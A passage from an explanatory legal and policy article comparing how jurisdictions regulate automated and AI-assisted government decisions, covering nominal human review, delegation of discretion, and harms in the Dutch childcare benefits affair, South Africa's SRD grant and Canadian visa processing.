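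The European Commission has also tried to loosen Article 22 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The Court of Justice had read the article as a ban that applies even if nobody complains, and Rijo reports that the Commission sought to change this reading. A compromise text from April 2026 would keep the ban with limited exceptions, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Its main concession is that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That text was not the final law, and Rijo's survey of October 2026 still describes the original Article 22 as the rule in force.

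### Laws that also cover assistance

Other governments have set thresholds that a system can meet even when an official plays a real part in the decision. These thresholds differ in how much influence the system must have.

In the United States, the White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI. A federal agency's use of AI is high-impact if the output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. An official's signature does not exempt a system, because an output can be the principal basis for a decision that a person makes. But the word "principal" is vague, and agencies classify their own systems. If an official weighs a fraud score, a bank statement and an interview, the agency can plausibly argue that the score was only one of three grounds.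 The memorandum also does not apply to state governments, which run most of the benefit systems that went wrong in Colorado, Florida and Texas.

The EU's AI Act normally classes an AI system as high-risk if it helps public authorities grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim essential benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify for this exemption if it is intended to perform a narrow procedural task or to prepare for a human assessment.

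This exemption is weak because it depends on a system's intended purpose, even though officials may use the system differently. A developer may intend a summary of a benefit appeal to prepare an official who will then read the file. If officials stop reading files, the summary materially influences the outcome, although its intended purpose has not changed. The Act does not allow the exemption for systems on the list that profile people, which are always high-risk. Fraud scoring normally involves profiling, but summarising an appeal may not.

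The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on systems on this list. On 13 May the member states' representatives confirmed a compromise that would move the date to 2 December 2027, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports. For AI in products such as machinery that other EU safety laws cover, the date would move to 2 August 2028. The Council agreed to approve the change if the European Parliament adopted the same text. A claimant harmed by a fraud score in 2026 therefore gets little help from these rules.

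Canada's threshold is lower. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to federal departments since 2019, covers technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". An agency cannot avoid the directive by adding a human reviewer, because the system would still assist the reviewer. However, Administrative Law Matters describes the directive as non-binding, with no sanctions for departments that fail to comply.

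Australia will have a broad threshold from 10 December 2026, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* (2026). The threshold covers a computer program that makes a decision, or does something "substantially and directly related" to making one, if the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The home-care algorithm clearly meets it because delegates must accept the level the algorithm produces. A program that only prints the letter probably does not, although the dispute in *Pintarich* arose from a program of that kind.

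Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* explains that organisations covered by the Australian rule must disclose their use of automated decisions in their privacy policies. An older woman could therefore learn that the department uses a program to classify people like her, but the duty does not entitle her to a human decision or an explanation of her own level. In July 2026 the government said it would develop a wider framework for automated decisions in federal agencies (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). An independent MP introduced a bill with the same aim in September.

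### One fraud score under seven tests

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model trained on past fraud cases to score every claimant from 0 to 100. A score above 80 produces a recommendation to stop payment, and a clerk signs the letter that stops the payment. The clerk in one office looks at the score for a few seconds and nearly always signs. The clerk in another reads the file, telephones the claimant and often rejects the recommendation. The table shows the likely result if the same case arose in each jurisdiction.

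| Test | Clerk signs at a glance | Clerk investigates first | What follows if the test is met |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pintarich*: mental process and outward act | Probably met, and the decision is the clerk's | Met, and the decision is the clerk's | A valid decision, which a court can review |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA: score plays a determining role | Probably met | Probably not met | Unlawful unless an exception applies |
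| UK: no meaningful human involvement | Probably met | Not met | Lawful, with safeguards such as human intervention |
| US: principal basis | Met | Depends on the weight she gives the score | Testing, monitoring and other safeguards |
| EU AI Act: materially influencing the outcome | High-risk, because the score profiles people | High-risk, for the same reason | Duties for developer and agency, from December 2027 under the compromise |
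| Canada: assists or replaces judgment | Met | Met | Impact assessment and graded safeguards |
| Australian privacy law: substantially and directly related | Met | Probably met | Disclosure in the privacy policy |

The European and British data protection tests distinguish the two offices best, but only someone who knows how the clerk works can apply them. The claimant cannot learn this from the letter, which is the same from both offices. Canada's test and Australia's new one are easier to apply from outside, because it is enough to know that the agency uses the score. However, they do little to show whether the clerk or the software settled the case.

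The answers also change if the agency replaces the model with a list of points that an official wrote, such as 30 points for a recent change of address and 50 for a late form. The claimant may lose the same money for the same reason, but the AI Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, and the American memorandum applies only to AI. Britain's regulator tends to treat a simple rule that a person set in advance as that person's decision. Poland's 24-question profile of unemployed people might therefore fall outside all three. The Canadian and Australian tests would still apply, since they do not depend on how the software works.

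Most of the tests are harder to apply to a third version of the case, in which a high score only sends a claim into a slow queue and an investigator still decides whether to pay. The wait may still significantly affect a family with no savings, and under the reasoning in SCHUFA, putting the family in that queue might itself count as a decision. Ordinary judicial review offers less protection. Administrative Law Matters notes that a regulator that has merely opened a file on someone usually owes them no enforceable duty of fairness until it takes concrete steps towards a sanction.

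### What a nominal reviewer costs

An agency has several reasons to put a human reviewer at the end of the process. The reviewer may catch errors, and her involvement may take the decision outside Article 22. In Australia, it may also mean that the agency doesn't have to ask Parliament for a new power. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes an administrative decision itself. A system that only recommends a result to a human delegate avoids that requirement, at least formally.

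Nominal review also costs much less than real review, so an agency has little financial reason to pay for more if nominal review satisfies the law. For an agency that makes 10,000 decisions a month, spending 30 seconds on each takes about 83 hours, or roughly half of one official's working month. If each file takes 20 minutes to read, a real review takes about 3,333 hours, which is the work of 21 officials.

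Even if an agency acts in good faith, its reviewers' workload may grow until they only have time to click through the outputs. At some point, the decisions then become solely automated within the meaning of Article 22. Nobody has a duty to notice when that happens, and a lawyer who approved the process at the start may never look at it again.

A law could remove much of this temptation by requiring the agency to prove that its reviewers take a real part in decisions. The agency has records of how long each review lasted and how often officials changed a result, while a claimant has only the letter. The GDPR goes partway by requiring organisations to be able to demonstrate that they follow its principles. A stricter law could treat a decision as automated unless the agency produced such records. This would burden honest agencies too, although most of their case-management systems should already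 store the information.

### The danger of covering every spreadsheet

A legislature could instead avoid the problem of token reviewers by covering everything that assists an official, as Canada's wording does. Read literally, that includes the spreadsheet a clerk uses to add up a tenant's income, the search engine she uses to find a regulation, and perhaps her calculator. If each of these needed an impact assessment, officials would soon fill in the forms by habit, and they might assess a fraud model no more carefully than a calculator.

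In the American federal inventory that Caputo cites, agencies classed about one use of AI in eight as high-impact, or 445 entries. A claimant or journalist can look through those more easily than the whole inventory, but the usefulness of the shorter list depends on how well agencies judge which outputs are a principal basis for decisions.

Exempting all spreadsheets would also be a mistake, because the formula that cut a disabled child's family to 360 in the invented rent scheme would fit in a single cell. It would be better to exempt a tool when an ordinary error in it would be obvious to the official or would not change the result. The clerk can check a sum of three payslips by eye, but nothing on the screen would show her that a formula doesn't account for a wheelchair.

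Governments can also attach light duties to a broad threshold and heavy duties to a narrow one. Disclosing that a program exists takes little effort, so it makes sense for Australia's new duty to cover programs that only contribute to decisions. A ban or a right to a fresh human decision is far more burdensome, and a legislature will want stronger evidence of the software's influence before imposing one. Canada grades duties within a single directive. Departments answer a questionnaire that places each system on one of four levels by likely impact. They can issue low-impact decisions without human involvement, but a human must make the final decision where the impact is high.

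The grading matters as much as the threshold, and it can be wrong. The Canadian levels depend partly on whether a decision's effects are brief and reversible. Administrative Law Matters notes that Robodebt, the Australian welfare-debt scheme, might not have counted as high-impact under the directive, because the government could reverse the debts.

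## May a public body hand a decision to software?

An agency may have had no right to let a program make a decision, even when everyone agrees that the program made it. Legislatures give most powers to a particular person or body, and courts enforce two old limits on how the holder may use them. The holder may not pass the power on without legal authority, and may not apply a fixed rule to every case whatever the facts, which lawyers call fettering discretion.

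### Two old rules

In the invented rent scheme, Parliament gave the power to the Secretary, let her appoint human delegates and told them to consider each household's circumstances. If the department removed the clerk and let the contractor's program issue the awards, it would pass the power to something the Act does not mention. A legislature can solve that problem with one sentence of legislation, as Britain did for social security in 1998 and Canada has done for immigration. Administrative Law Matters attributes these clauses to worry about passing on a power, but doubts that they are much use, because an authorised computer's decisions must still meet the other requirements of administrative law.

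The rule against fettering discretion allows an agency to adopt a policy but requires it to consider exceptions. A department with forty thousand applications needs a policy, and it can tell its clerks to count rent normally only up to 800 a month, provided that they listen to a tenant who has a good reason for paying more. A program with no field for a tenant's wheelchair use can't consider that reason. Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, a comparison of national legal systems, reports that British authorities may generally use algorithms unless a specific rule forbids it, but that a court could treat an overly rigid algorithm as a surrender of discretion.

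The clerk's signature satisfies the first rule but not the second. A clerk who applies the cap without exception exercises no more discretion than the program would. A tenant who makes this argument therefore doesn't have to prove anything about computers. A record of forty thousand awards that never depart from the cap would be good evidence.

When an agency automates a decision, someone still exercises discretion, but does so earlier. Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a town that hires a company to write an algorithm to plan its bus routes. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a shorter average journey against lower costs, or against the inconvenience to passengers whose stop moves 900 metres. If the town asks for a single plan, the company's technicians make that choice, perhaps without noticing. Ferrari Zumbini suggests that the town could ask for several plans with different weightings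 and choose between them. That works for one bus network, but a rent office cannot foresee every household's circumstances, even if it chooses its weightings openly.

### Treating the computer's decision as the Secretary's

Australian legislation usually addresses the first rule with a deeming clause, which requires courts to treat something as true whether or not it happened. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's current advice on automated decisions, *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), an Act that lets a computer decide must nominate someone with ultimate responsibility. Typically the Act says that the computer's decision is "taken to be made by" that person, usually a minister or the head of the agency.

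If the rent Act had such a clause, the award of 360 would be the Secretary's decision even if the program calculated it without her involvement. The tenant would have a decision to challenge and an office-holder to name in the claim. The department could not argue, as the tax office did in *Pintarich*, that nobody had reached a conclusion. But nobody would have considered the wheelchair. If a judge asked why the Secretary thought 360 was a reasonable contribution, her lawyers could explain the formula, but they would have to admit that she had never thought about this family.

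The clause may not even identify an individual. OPC says the nominee must be a natural person, yet its list of usual nominees includes the agency itself where the agency is a separate legal entity. Spain's law on automated acts likewise attributes them to the public authority. According to Ferrari Zumbini, Austria's federal tax law goes further and treats an automated decision as approved simply because the authority's own IT system generated it.

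A deeming clause also leaves open whether the computer may exercise discretion. OPC warns agencies that Senate committees will look for programs that apply predetermined criteria inflexibly. It tells agencies to seek advice before automating judgements such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts, but does not rule such automation out. Each Australian Act can therefore set a different limit on automated discretion. The Robodebt Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill an independent MP introduced in September 2026 would impose one, with mandatory human oversight and rights of review.

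### Germany: only where nothing is left to choose

Germany has a general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which Ludwigs and Velling date to 1 January 2017. The section, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets a machine issue an administrative decision entirely by itself only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". That margin is the latitude courts allow officials in some evaluations, such as marking an exam.

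Germany's household fee for public broadcasting is a typical case. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* allows broadcasters to issue fee notices automatically, again only where no discretion or margin of assessment exists. The German approach requires lawmakers to state openly which decisions a machine may make, and anyone can look them up.

German law distinguishes a margin of assessment from a merely vague term, which courts interpret for themselves. A vague term therefore need not prevent automation. In practice the line is less clear, because a programmer has to give the term one fixed meaning before any court has interpreted it.

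Even where the law leaves an agency no choice, a form may fail to collect a relevant fact. Germany therefore requires agencies that automate decisions to consider relevant facts that a person reports and the automated process would miss. A bill in the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, included both this duty and the wording of section 35a. The duty would help a tenant who wrote to the office about a wheelchair, provided someone read the letter, but not a tenant who assumed that the form had asked for everything relevant.

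### Finland: a signed decision to switch the system on

A Finnish law of 2023 gives agencies a general power to automate and regulates how they use it. Under the country's Administrative Procedure Act (Finlex, *Administrative law*, 2003), a computer may close a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. The computer must follow processing rules that the agency has drawn up in advance from the applicable law. Hirvonen (2023), a Finnish legal researcher, describes the scope as limited to rule-based, fully automated decisions, which excludes a model that learns its own rules from past cases. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it doesn't use learning AI for automated decisions.

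A prior human assessment would suit the rent scheme well. The clerk could decide that this family needs a building with a lift and record that its full rent counts. The program could then calculate 0.5 × 900 − 0.2 × 200 = 410 and send the letter.

Before an agency starts using a system, it must make a formal deployment decision. Section 28d of the Information Management Act, which Cyberday's *Content library* reproduces, requires the decision to state the legal grounds, the supporting documents, the dates, who made it and where to get more information. A change that affects the conditions for using the system requires a new decision. The agency must keep each decision for at least five years after it retires the system. The act that introduced these duties, *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023), also requires the agency to document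 how it divides tasks among the people responsible. *Instructions and support*, from the state's Työmarkkinatori, includes a published deployment decision that goes through the legal conditions for automation.

Such a law would have required somebody in Colorado to approve the decision tables that imposed an income limit on women with cancer. That person might not have read all the tables, but a journalist could have found out who approved them. Finnish letters must say that a computer decided the case and where to find the deployment decision. They need not name an official who can answer questions, so the recipient may have to search for one.

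The Finnish rules have a larger gap. The patent and registration office (PRH) explains that its system also drafts decisions for an officer to finalise, and that the Act does not count this as automated decision-making. PRH is open about this, but it does not need a deployment decision for software that only drafts.

### Italy and France: conditions on the algorithm

Italian judges approached the question through a dispute rather than a statute. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools across the country, and some were sent far from home and could not find out why. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for teachers who had challenged their postings. Ferrari Zumbini reads its ruling 2270 of that year as permitting algorithms even where the law leaves discretion, provided the agency meets transparency, participation and non-discrimination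 requirements. Further rulings that December also required that a human be able to check and reject the result.

Under the Italian approach, a teacher can challenge the criteria behind a posting as well as the posting itself. The human check is hard to carry out because a posting algorithm fills all the places together. An official who moves one teacher to Naples has to move another out, and cannot judge whether a single posting is fair without looking at many others.

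Italy's Law 132 of 2025 lets public bodies use AI only to support a person, who remains solely responsible for the decision. Ferrari Zumbini concludes that this effectively excludes fully automated decisions, though it is not yet clear how agencies will apply the law. The law may not cover simple programs that are not AI, and it does not ensure that the responsible person has time to read the file.

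In June 2018 the French Constitutional Council upheld a law that widened public bodies' use of automated decisions, but it set a limit. An agency may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval. The agency must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system processed the case. This keeps a human in charge of every change to the rules, but an agency can still train a complex model once and then freeze it, although it might struggle to explain the results. The limit also applies only where the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so an official's signature may be enough to avoid it.

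The rent scheme, with its fixed formula and its discretion over what is reasonable, would come out differently in each country:

| | The program issues awards alone | The clerk signs every award |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, with a deeming clause | Authorised, but the cap may still surrender discretion | Valid delegation, but the cap may still surrender discretion |
| Germany | Forbidden, because the Act leaves discretion | Section 35a does not apply |
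| Finland | Forbidden unless an official first assesses the household's circumstances | The 2023 rules do not apply |
| Italy | Forbidden for AI, and case law requires a human check on other programs | Allowed if the clerk can really reject the amount |
| France | A fixed formula passes the 2018 test if the agency can explain it | The limit on self-learning systems does not apply |

A department could avoid the German and Finnish limits on full automation by keeping a clerk who always accepts the software's result. Other rules might still prohibit this, since German courts can also annul a decision when an official fails to use her discretion. But the tenant would have to find out that the clerk never uses hers, and would receive the same 360 in the meantime.

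### Can existing law cope?

Cary Coglianese, an American legal scholar, believes that most existing principles of administrative law can accommodate automation. Officials already rely on machines they cannot explain. An inspector who penalises a food company for storing perishable goods too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, not how it works. Coglianese argues that an agency could similarly justify an algorithm by stating its purpose, showing that the agency considered the main design options, and demonstrating that the algorithm's results are at least as good as those of the process it replaces. American courts have long deferred to agencies on such technical questions.

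Coglianese goes further and sees automation as fulfilling an old aim of administrative law, which developed largely to control officials' discretion. A program does not take bribes or neglect its work. Its designers must also define its objective with mathematical precision, which is more than legislatures usually do. But Coglianese thinks empathy could be lost, and wants people to keep the chance to speak to a human and have their situation acknowledged.

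The comparison with a thermometer works for predictions that someone can check later, but no instrument measures a reasonable contribution to rent. Suppose a program matched the clerks' past awards in 97 per cent of forty thousand cases. To find out whether the program or the clerk was right in the other 1,200, someone would have to make the judgement that the program replaced.

Tests of accuracy also miss errors of law. Colorado's software could have applied its unlawful income limit for cancer patients perfectly every time. Since 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A precisely defined objective improves accountability only if someone with authority chose it. Coglianese accepts this by assuming that the designers answer to the public. In the rent scheme, a contractor unknown to the public chose the cap.

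### Must a human make some decisions?

The constitution of Bremen, a German state, declares that humans stand above technology and machines. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* bases a rule for public decisions on a similar idea. It argues for a "non-delegable core" of decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. It says a human must take part in making these decisions, and that supervising from a distance, reviewing results afterwards or having a second AI check the first isn't enough.

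In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument might weaken as software improves. The article bases its case instead on responsibility, which it says software cannot bear however good its results. It acknowledges that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. It also predicts that the problem will get worse as systems improve, because officials find it harder to question a system that is usually right.

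As a legal test, the four criteria are too broad. A speeding fine exercises coercive power, but Dutch computers have issued such fines since 1990, and a human would add little where the law fixes the amount. The article leaves the exact boundary in fields such as welfare and immigration to later work. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) suggests reserving far fewer decisions for humans, based on their significance for human life, and gives the military use of autonomous AI as an example. That would leave almost every benefit decision open to software.

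The argument from responsibility also shows only that some human must answer for a decision. A deeming clause supplies that person, and ministers have always answered for thousands of decisions they never saw. A defender of the core can reply that the Secretary can answer only for adopting the program, while the tenant wants to know why this family received 360. That reply is strong where the law calls for a judgement about a particular household, but weak where the law prescribes the sum, because the tenant can then find the reason in the statute.

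Critics of the core also point out that humans wrote the rules, so a decision that follows them is already a human one. The article answers that the core covers only decisions for which no rule written in advance is adequate. The contractor who typed 800 did not decide that a boy in a wheelchair should live without a lift, because the contractor never thought of him. This answer is convincing, but it depends on gaps in the rules, not on who can bear responsibility. That makes it close to the old rule against surrendering discretion, which courts already enforce.

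Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025), in *The Inscrutable Code?*, raise a different doubt, sharing Citron's concern that programmers in effect make rules without the public scrutiny that legislation gets. On this view, it matters little that a human wrote the rule if that person had no authority to make it and nobody could examine it. Finland's system partly meets this objection because the agency must derive its processing rules from the statute and an identifiable person must approve their use.

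Machine learning weakens the arguments on both sides. Nobody wrote the rules that a model learned from past cases, so its designers can hardly claim its decisions as their own. But a language model can respond to facts that its designers never foresaw. Given a letter about the wheelchair, it might recommend counting the full rent, which the contractor's formula could not do. The objection that rules have gaps is then much weaker, and the case for a human decision-maker depends mainly on responsibility. If such a model set fairer awards than the clerks, insisting on a clerk's decision would cost some families money. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* recognises this cost, saying that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve outcomes.

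One compromise is to let software approve applications but allow only a human to refuse them. Canada does something similar with some visa applications, where software approves eligibility in simple cases and officers review the complex ones. An applicant has little reason to complain that no human considered an approval. But Administrative Law Matters warns that officers who see only the harder files may become more suspicious of them, so automatic approvals for some applicants could make refusals more likely for the rest.

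## What happens to the people affected?

Officials make mistakes too, and losing its rent money hurts a family just as much when a person made the decision. But when software decides, its mistakes tend to hit the same people repeatedly, and those people often have to find and disprove the error themselves.

### The same people every month

Two hypothetical offices each handle monthly benefit claims from the same 100,000 people, all of whom qualify. In one office, officials wrongly refuse 8 per cent of claims at random. In the other, a program wrongly refuses 4 per cent, always for the same reason. Over three months, the officials refuse about 22,000 people at least once (100,000 × (1 − 0.92³)), but only about 51 people three times in a row (100,000 × 0.08³). The program refuses the same 4,000 people all three times. Many households can get through one missed payment by borrowing, but far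 fewer can get through three.

Officials' errors follow patterns. An official who distrusts foreigners, for example, may refuse the same foreign applicant every month, but that applicant has some chance of getting a different official next time.

The burden of proof can also move to the claimant. If an agency's computer treats a mismatch between two databases as evidence, the claimant has to prove that one of the records is wrong, even though she may never have seen either. This happened to the British families who lost child benefit over their travel records, and something similar happened to people under Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's unemployment-fraud system.

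A claimant also needs to know what to disprove. The tenant in the invented rent scheme gets a letter that states the award of 360 but doesn't mention the cap on rent. She may assume the office has her income wrong and send in her payslips, which won't change the award.

A delay can do as much damage as a refusal, even though the agency's statistics count a late approval as an approval. Rent money that arrives after six weeks is too late for a family evicted in the fourth week, and a visa to attend a wedding is useless if it is issued afterwards.

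People whose lives are hard to record are most at risk, such as those who share a bank account, work irregular hours, or have a name that two agencies spell differently. Poor people and migrants are more likely to be in this position, so a program can treat them worse even if nobody intended it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' estimates, and settles the final amount later. A low-income family with two small children can receive more than €10,000 a year, so repaying it can be ruinous.

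In 2013 the authority began using a risk classification model trained on earlier cases to identify applications likely to be incorrect. Officials checked the applications with the highest risk scores by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no explanation of the scores. An official reviewing a mother's application therefore had to search the file for a reason it had been rated risky.

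The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model's indicators included whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority did not need this indicator, because a foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on living in the country lawfully. The regulator called its use discriminatory, and in 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. Officials had also used nationality themselves, for example by searching for other claimants of the same nationality when they suspected a group of organised fraud.

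After a claim was flagged, the authority could stop the payments and demand contracts, invoices and proof that the parents had paid their own share of the costs. If something was missing, it often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A parent who received €10,000 and could prove 95 per cent of her childcare costs would have had to repay €500 under a proportionate rule, but under the authority's all-or-nothing approach she owed the full €10,000. The Dutch Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that approach until October 2019. Parents whom officials accused of intent or gross negligence could not get a normal repayment plan.

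In 2017 an inquiry by the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry, into fraud policy more widely, reported in 2024.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

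No reliable percentage exists, because the compensation totals do not separate parents the model flagged from parents officials picked in other ways. The history suggests that the law and its enforcement did more damage than the model.

The compensation scheme covers benefits paid as far back as 2005, eight years before the model. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report came to the authority's attention because investigators suspected their childminding agency, not because of a risk score, so they would have lost their benefit even without the model.

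A proportionate law would have helped nearly everyone affected. The parent with 95 per cent of her receipts would have owed €500, although the model could still have singled out foreign parents, who would have faced the same intrusive checks and stopped payments. The law largely determined how much a parent lost, while the model influenced which parents officials examined. If officials had chosen the same number of files at random, the debts could have been just as large, but non-Dutch parents would probably have made up a smaller share of the victims.

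The model also made officials' suspicion look objective. Its effect on their decisions is hard to measure because they had to find a fault in the file before they could reclaim anything, and the rules were so strict that they could find one in many honest applications.

### Counting and compensating the victims

About 69,500 parents applied for compensation by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in the Dutch government's official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen. The government had assessed nearly all the applications by the end of 2025. Every parent it recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000. In answers published by the upper house of parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2026), the government said that about 60 per cent of recognised parents had received exactly that sum, and that payments averaged about €40,400 and totalled more than €1.7 billion. Dividing the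 total by the average gives about 42,000 recognised parents.

The true number of victims may be much lower. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which relied on seven people closely involved in the assessments. They said the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. If they are right, nearly half of the recognised parents were not victims, and the government paid them at least €600 million. The ministry replied that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. It does not plan to do that or to ask for the money back.

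NRC also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and that the mistaken payments had slowed help for the real victims. The state, which had for years demanded that parents prove every euro, apparently checked too little when it paid compensation.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a home or job. One of the organisations handling these claims completes about 300 a month but needs to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At the current pace, more than 5,000 parents would still be waiting then. The government has set up a task force to speed up the work.

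Money can't fully repair what happened to some of the children. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that the government had promised to review the files of all the children whom the authorities removed from affected families, but will not do so for now. One couple's daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently returned from a foster family. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), states that a court in The Hague held the state liable on 25 November 2026 for harm to the children of an affected parent. If other courts follow that ruling, the state may also owe money to the children of other affected parents.

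### South Africa's online-only grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, for adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23. Since April 2022 people have had to apply online, while applicants for the country's other social grants can get help at an office.

Two automated checks then test whether the applicant is poor enough. One searches for her name in government databases of taxpayers, students on financial aid and people with unemployment insurance. In the other, her bank reports how much money entered her account that month. If the total exceeds R624, she does not qualify. When the results conflict, the bank's figure overrides the database result.

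The bank check counts deposits as income regardless of their purpose. Suppose a woman with no income receives R700 from her brother towards their mother's funeral. The system treats the R700 as her income and refuses her the grant. The same can happen to someone who takes out a small loan or lets a relative use her account.

Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged these rules, and in January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) ruled that the online-only requirement was unconstitutional because many poor people have no smartphone or reliable internet. The government had suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a phone from their chief, but the judge dismissed this as irrelevant.

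Twala defined income as money that someone regularly receives from work, business or investments, a definition that excludes the brother's R700. He struck down both automated checks. Everyone in the case accepted that the databases were out of date, yet the government expected applicants to correct them. Twala called this "absurd" because the databases belong to the government. The social security agency had described the bank check as a blunt instrument.

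Applicants could appeal against a refusal but could not submit new evidence, so the woman could not have produced the funeral bill and her appeal would have repeated the original mistake. The government conceded that this process was too narrow, and Twala ordered it to accept new evidence. He also found that between 10 and 15 per cent of approved applicants went unpaid each month, and ordered the agency to produce a plan to fix this.

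The treasury argued that a grant for millions of people needs strong protection against fraud, and that no other method could prove a person's income as reliably. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but concluded that these served to save money by excluding eligible people. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people qualified but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

The number of eligible people the software turned away is uncertain. The campaigners cited research from 2021 suggesting that the system wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35 per cent, but the court did not adopt that figure. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when online applications became compulsory. The government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 at that time, so automation cannot explain the whole fall.

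Part of the harm came from policy, because a clerk ordered to count every deposit as income would also have refused the woman. But she could have told a clerk about the funeral, and the clerk could have reported that the rule was hurting people it was not meant for.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the judges asked whether the online system unfairly excluded people without phones or digital skills, and whether the government's kiosks helped them enough. The government warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled by 25 November. About eight million people receive the grant, which the government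 has extended until March 2028. The government's plans for a permanent replacement are on hold until the judgment.

### Waiting for a Canadian visa

Canada's immigration department uses a model to sort applications for temporary resident (visitor) visas by complexity. The model can approve a simple application's eligibility, but an officer must check whether the person may enter the country, and only an officer can refuse a visa. Officers do not see the model's rules or its analysis of a case, so they are less likely than the Dutch officials to look for faults in an application because a computer marked it as suspicious.

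Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the official account of this system with what applicants wrote about getting a visa. They read the department's impact assessment and a review by Canada's National Research Council. They then collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration and used software to group them into 42 topics. They closely analysed the three topics specifically about visitor visas, which made up about 5 per cent of the posts.

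The official documents describe a well-run system. The model is a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The department preferred it to more complex models because it is easier to explain. The assessment rates the system's overall impact as moderate, with "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. But only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a detailed explanation, and many of the supporting documents are not public.

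Applicants, by contrast, were guessing at the criteria. One wrote about a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour stopover and had reported C$1,500 for the trip. The refusal letter said his finances were insufficient, and the writer asked, "Is this not enough?" An Afghan living in Kuwait wanted to know how much money to show and whether to apply with his family or alone. Others asked whether an American visa would speed up the process. Das and colleagues warn that applicants who guess at the criteria may tailor or misstate their answers, which gives officers more to verify and could lengthen the wait for others.

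Many people worried about the wait itself. One applicant saw the official processing time rise from about 210 days to more than 390. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth, but the department had already refused them once, and she feared that a second refusal would harm their chances later. If her parents missed the birth, a later approval could not undo that, so an assessment that treats a refusal as reversible leaves out this kind of harm.

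Das and colleagues call these problems asymmetries. Auditors can understand the model but applicants cannot, people's nationality and location affect how exposed they feel to delay or scrutiny, and waiting harms families in ways the assessment leaves out.

The study does not show that the model caused the refusals or long waits. Officers wrote the refusals, and some of the generic wording in them may be connected with Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that summarises files. Waits also depend on staffing and the number of applications. Das and colleagues say that the posts do not represent applicants in general, and people who got a visa quickly had less reason to post. The study is better evidence that applicants could not find out how the model had handled their cases, even though the department chose one that is easy to explain.

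### Would officials do better?

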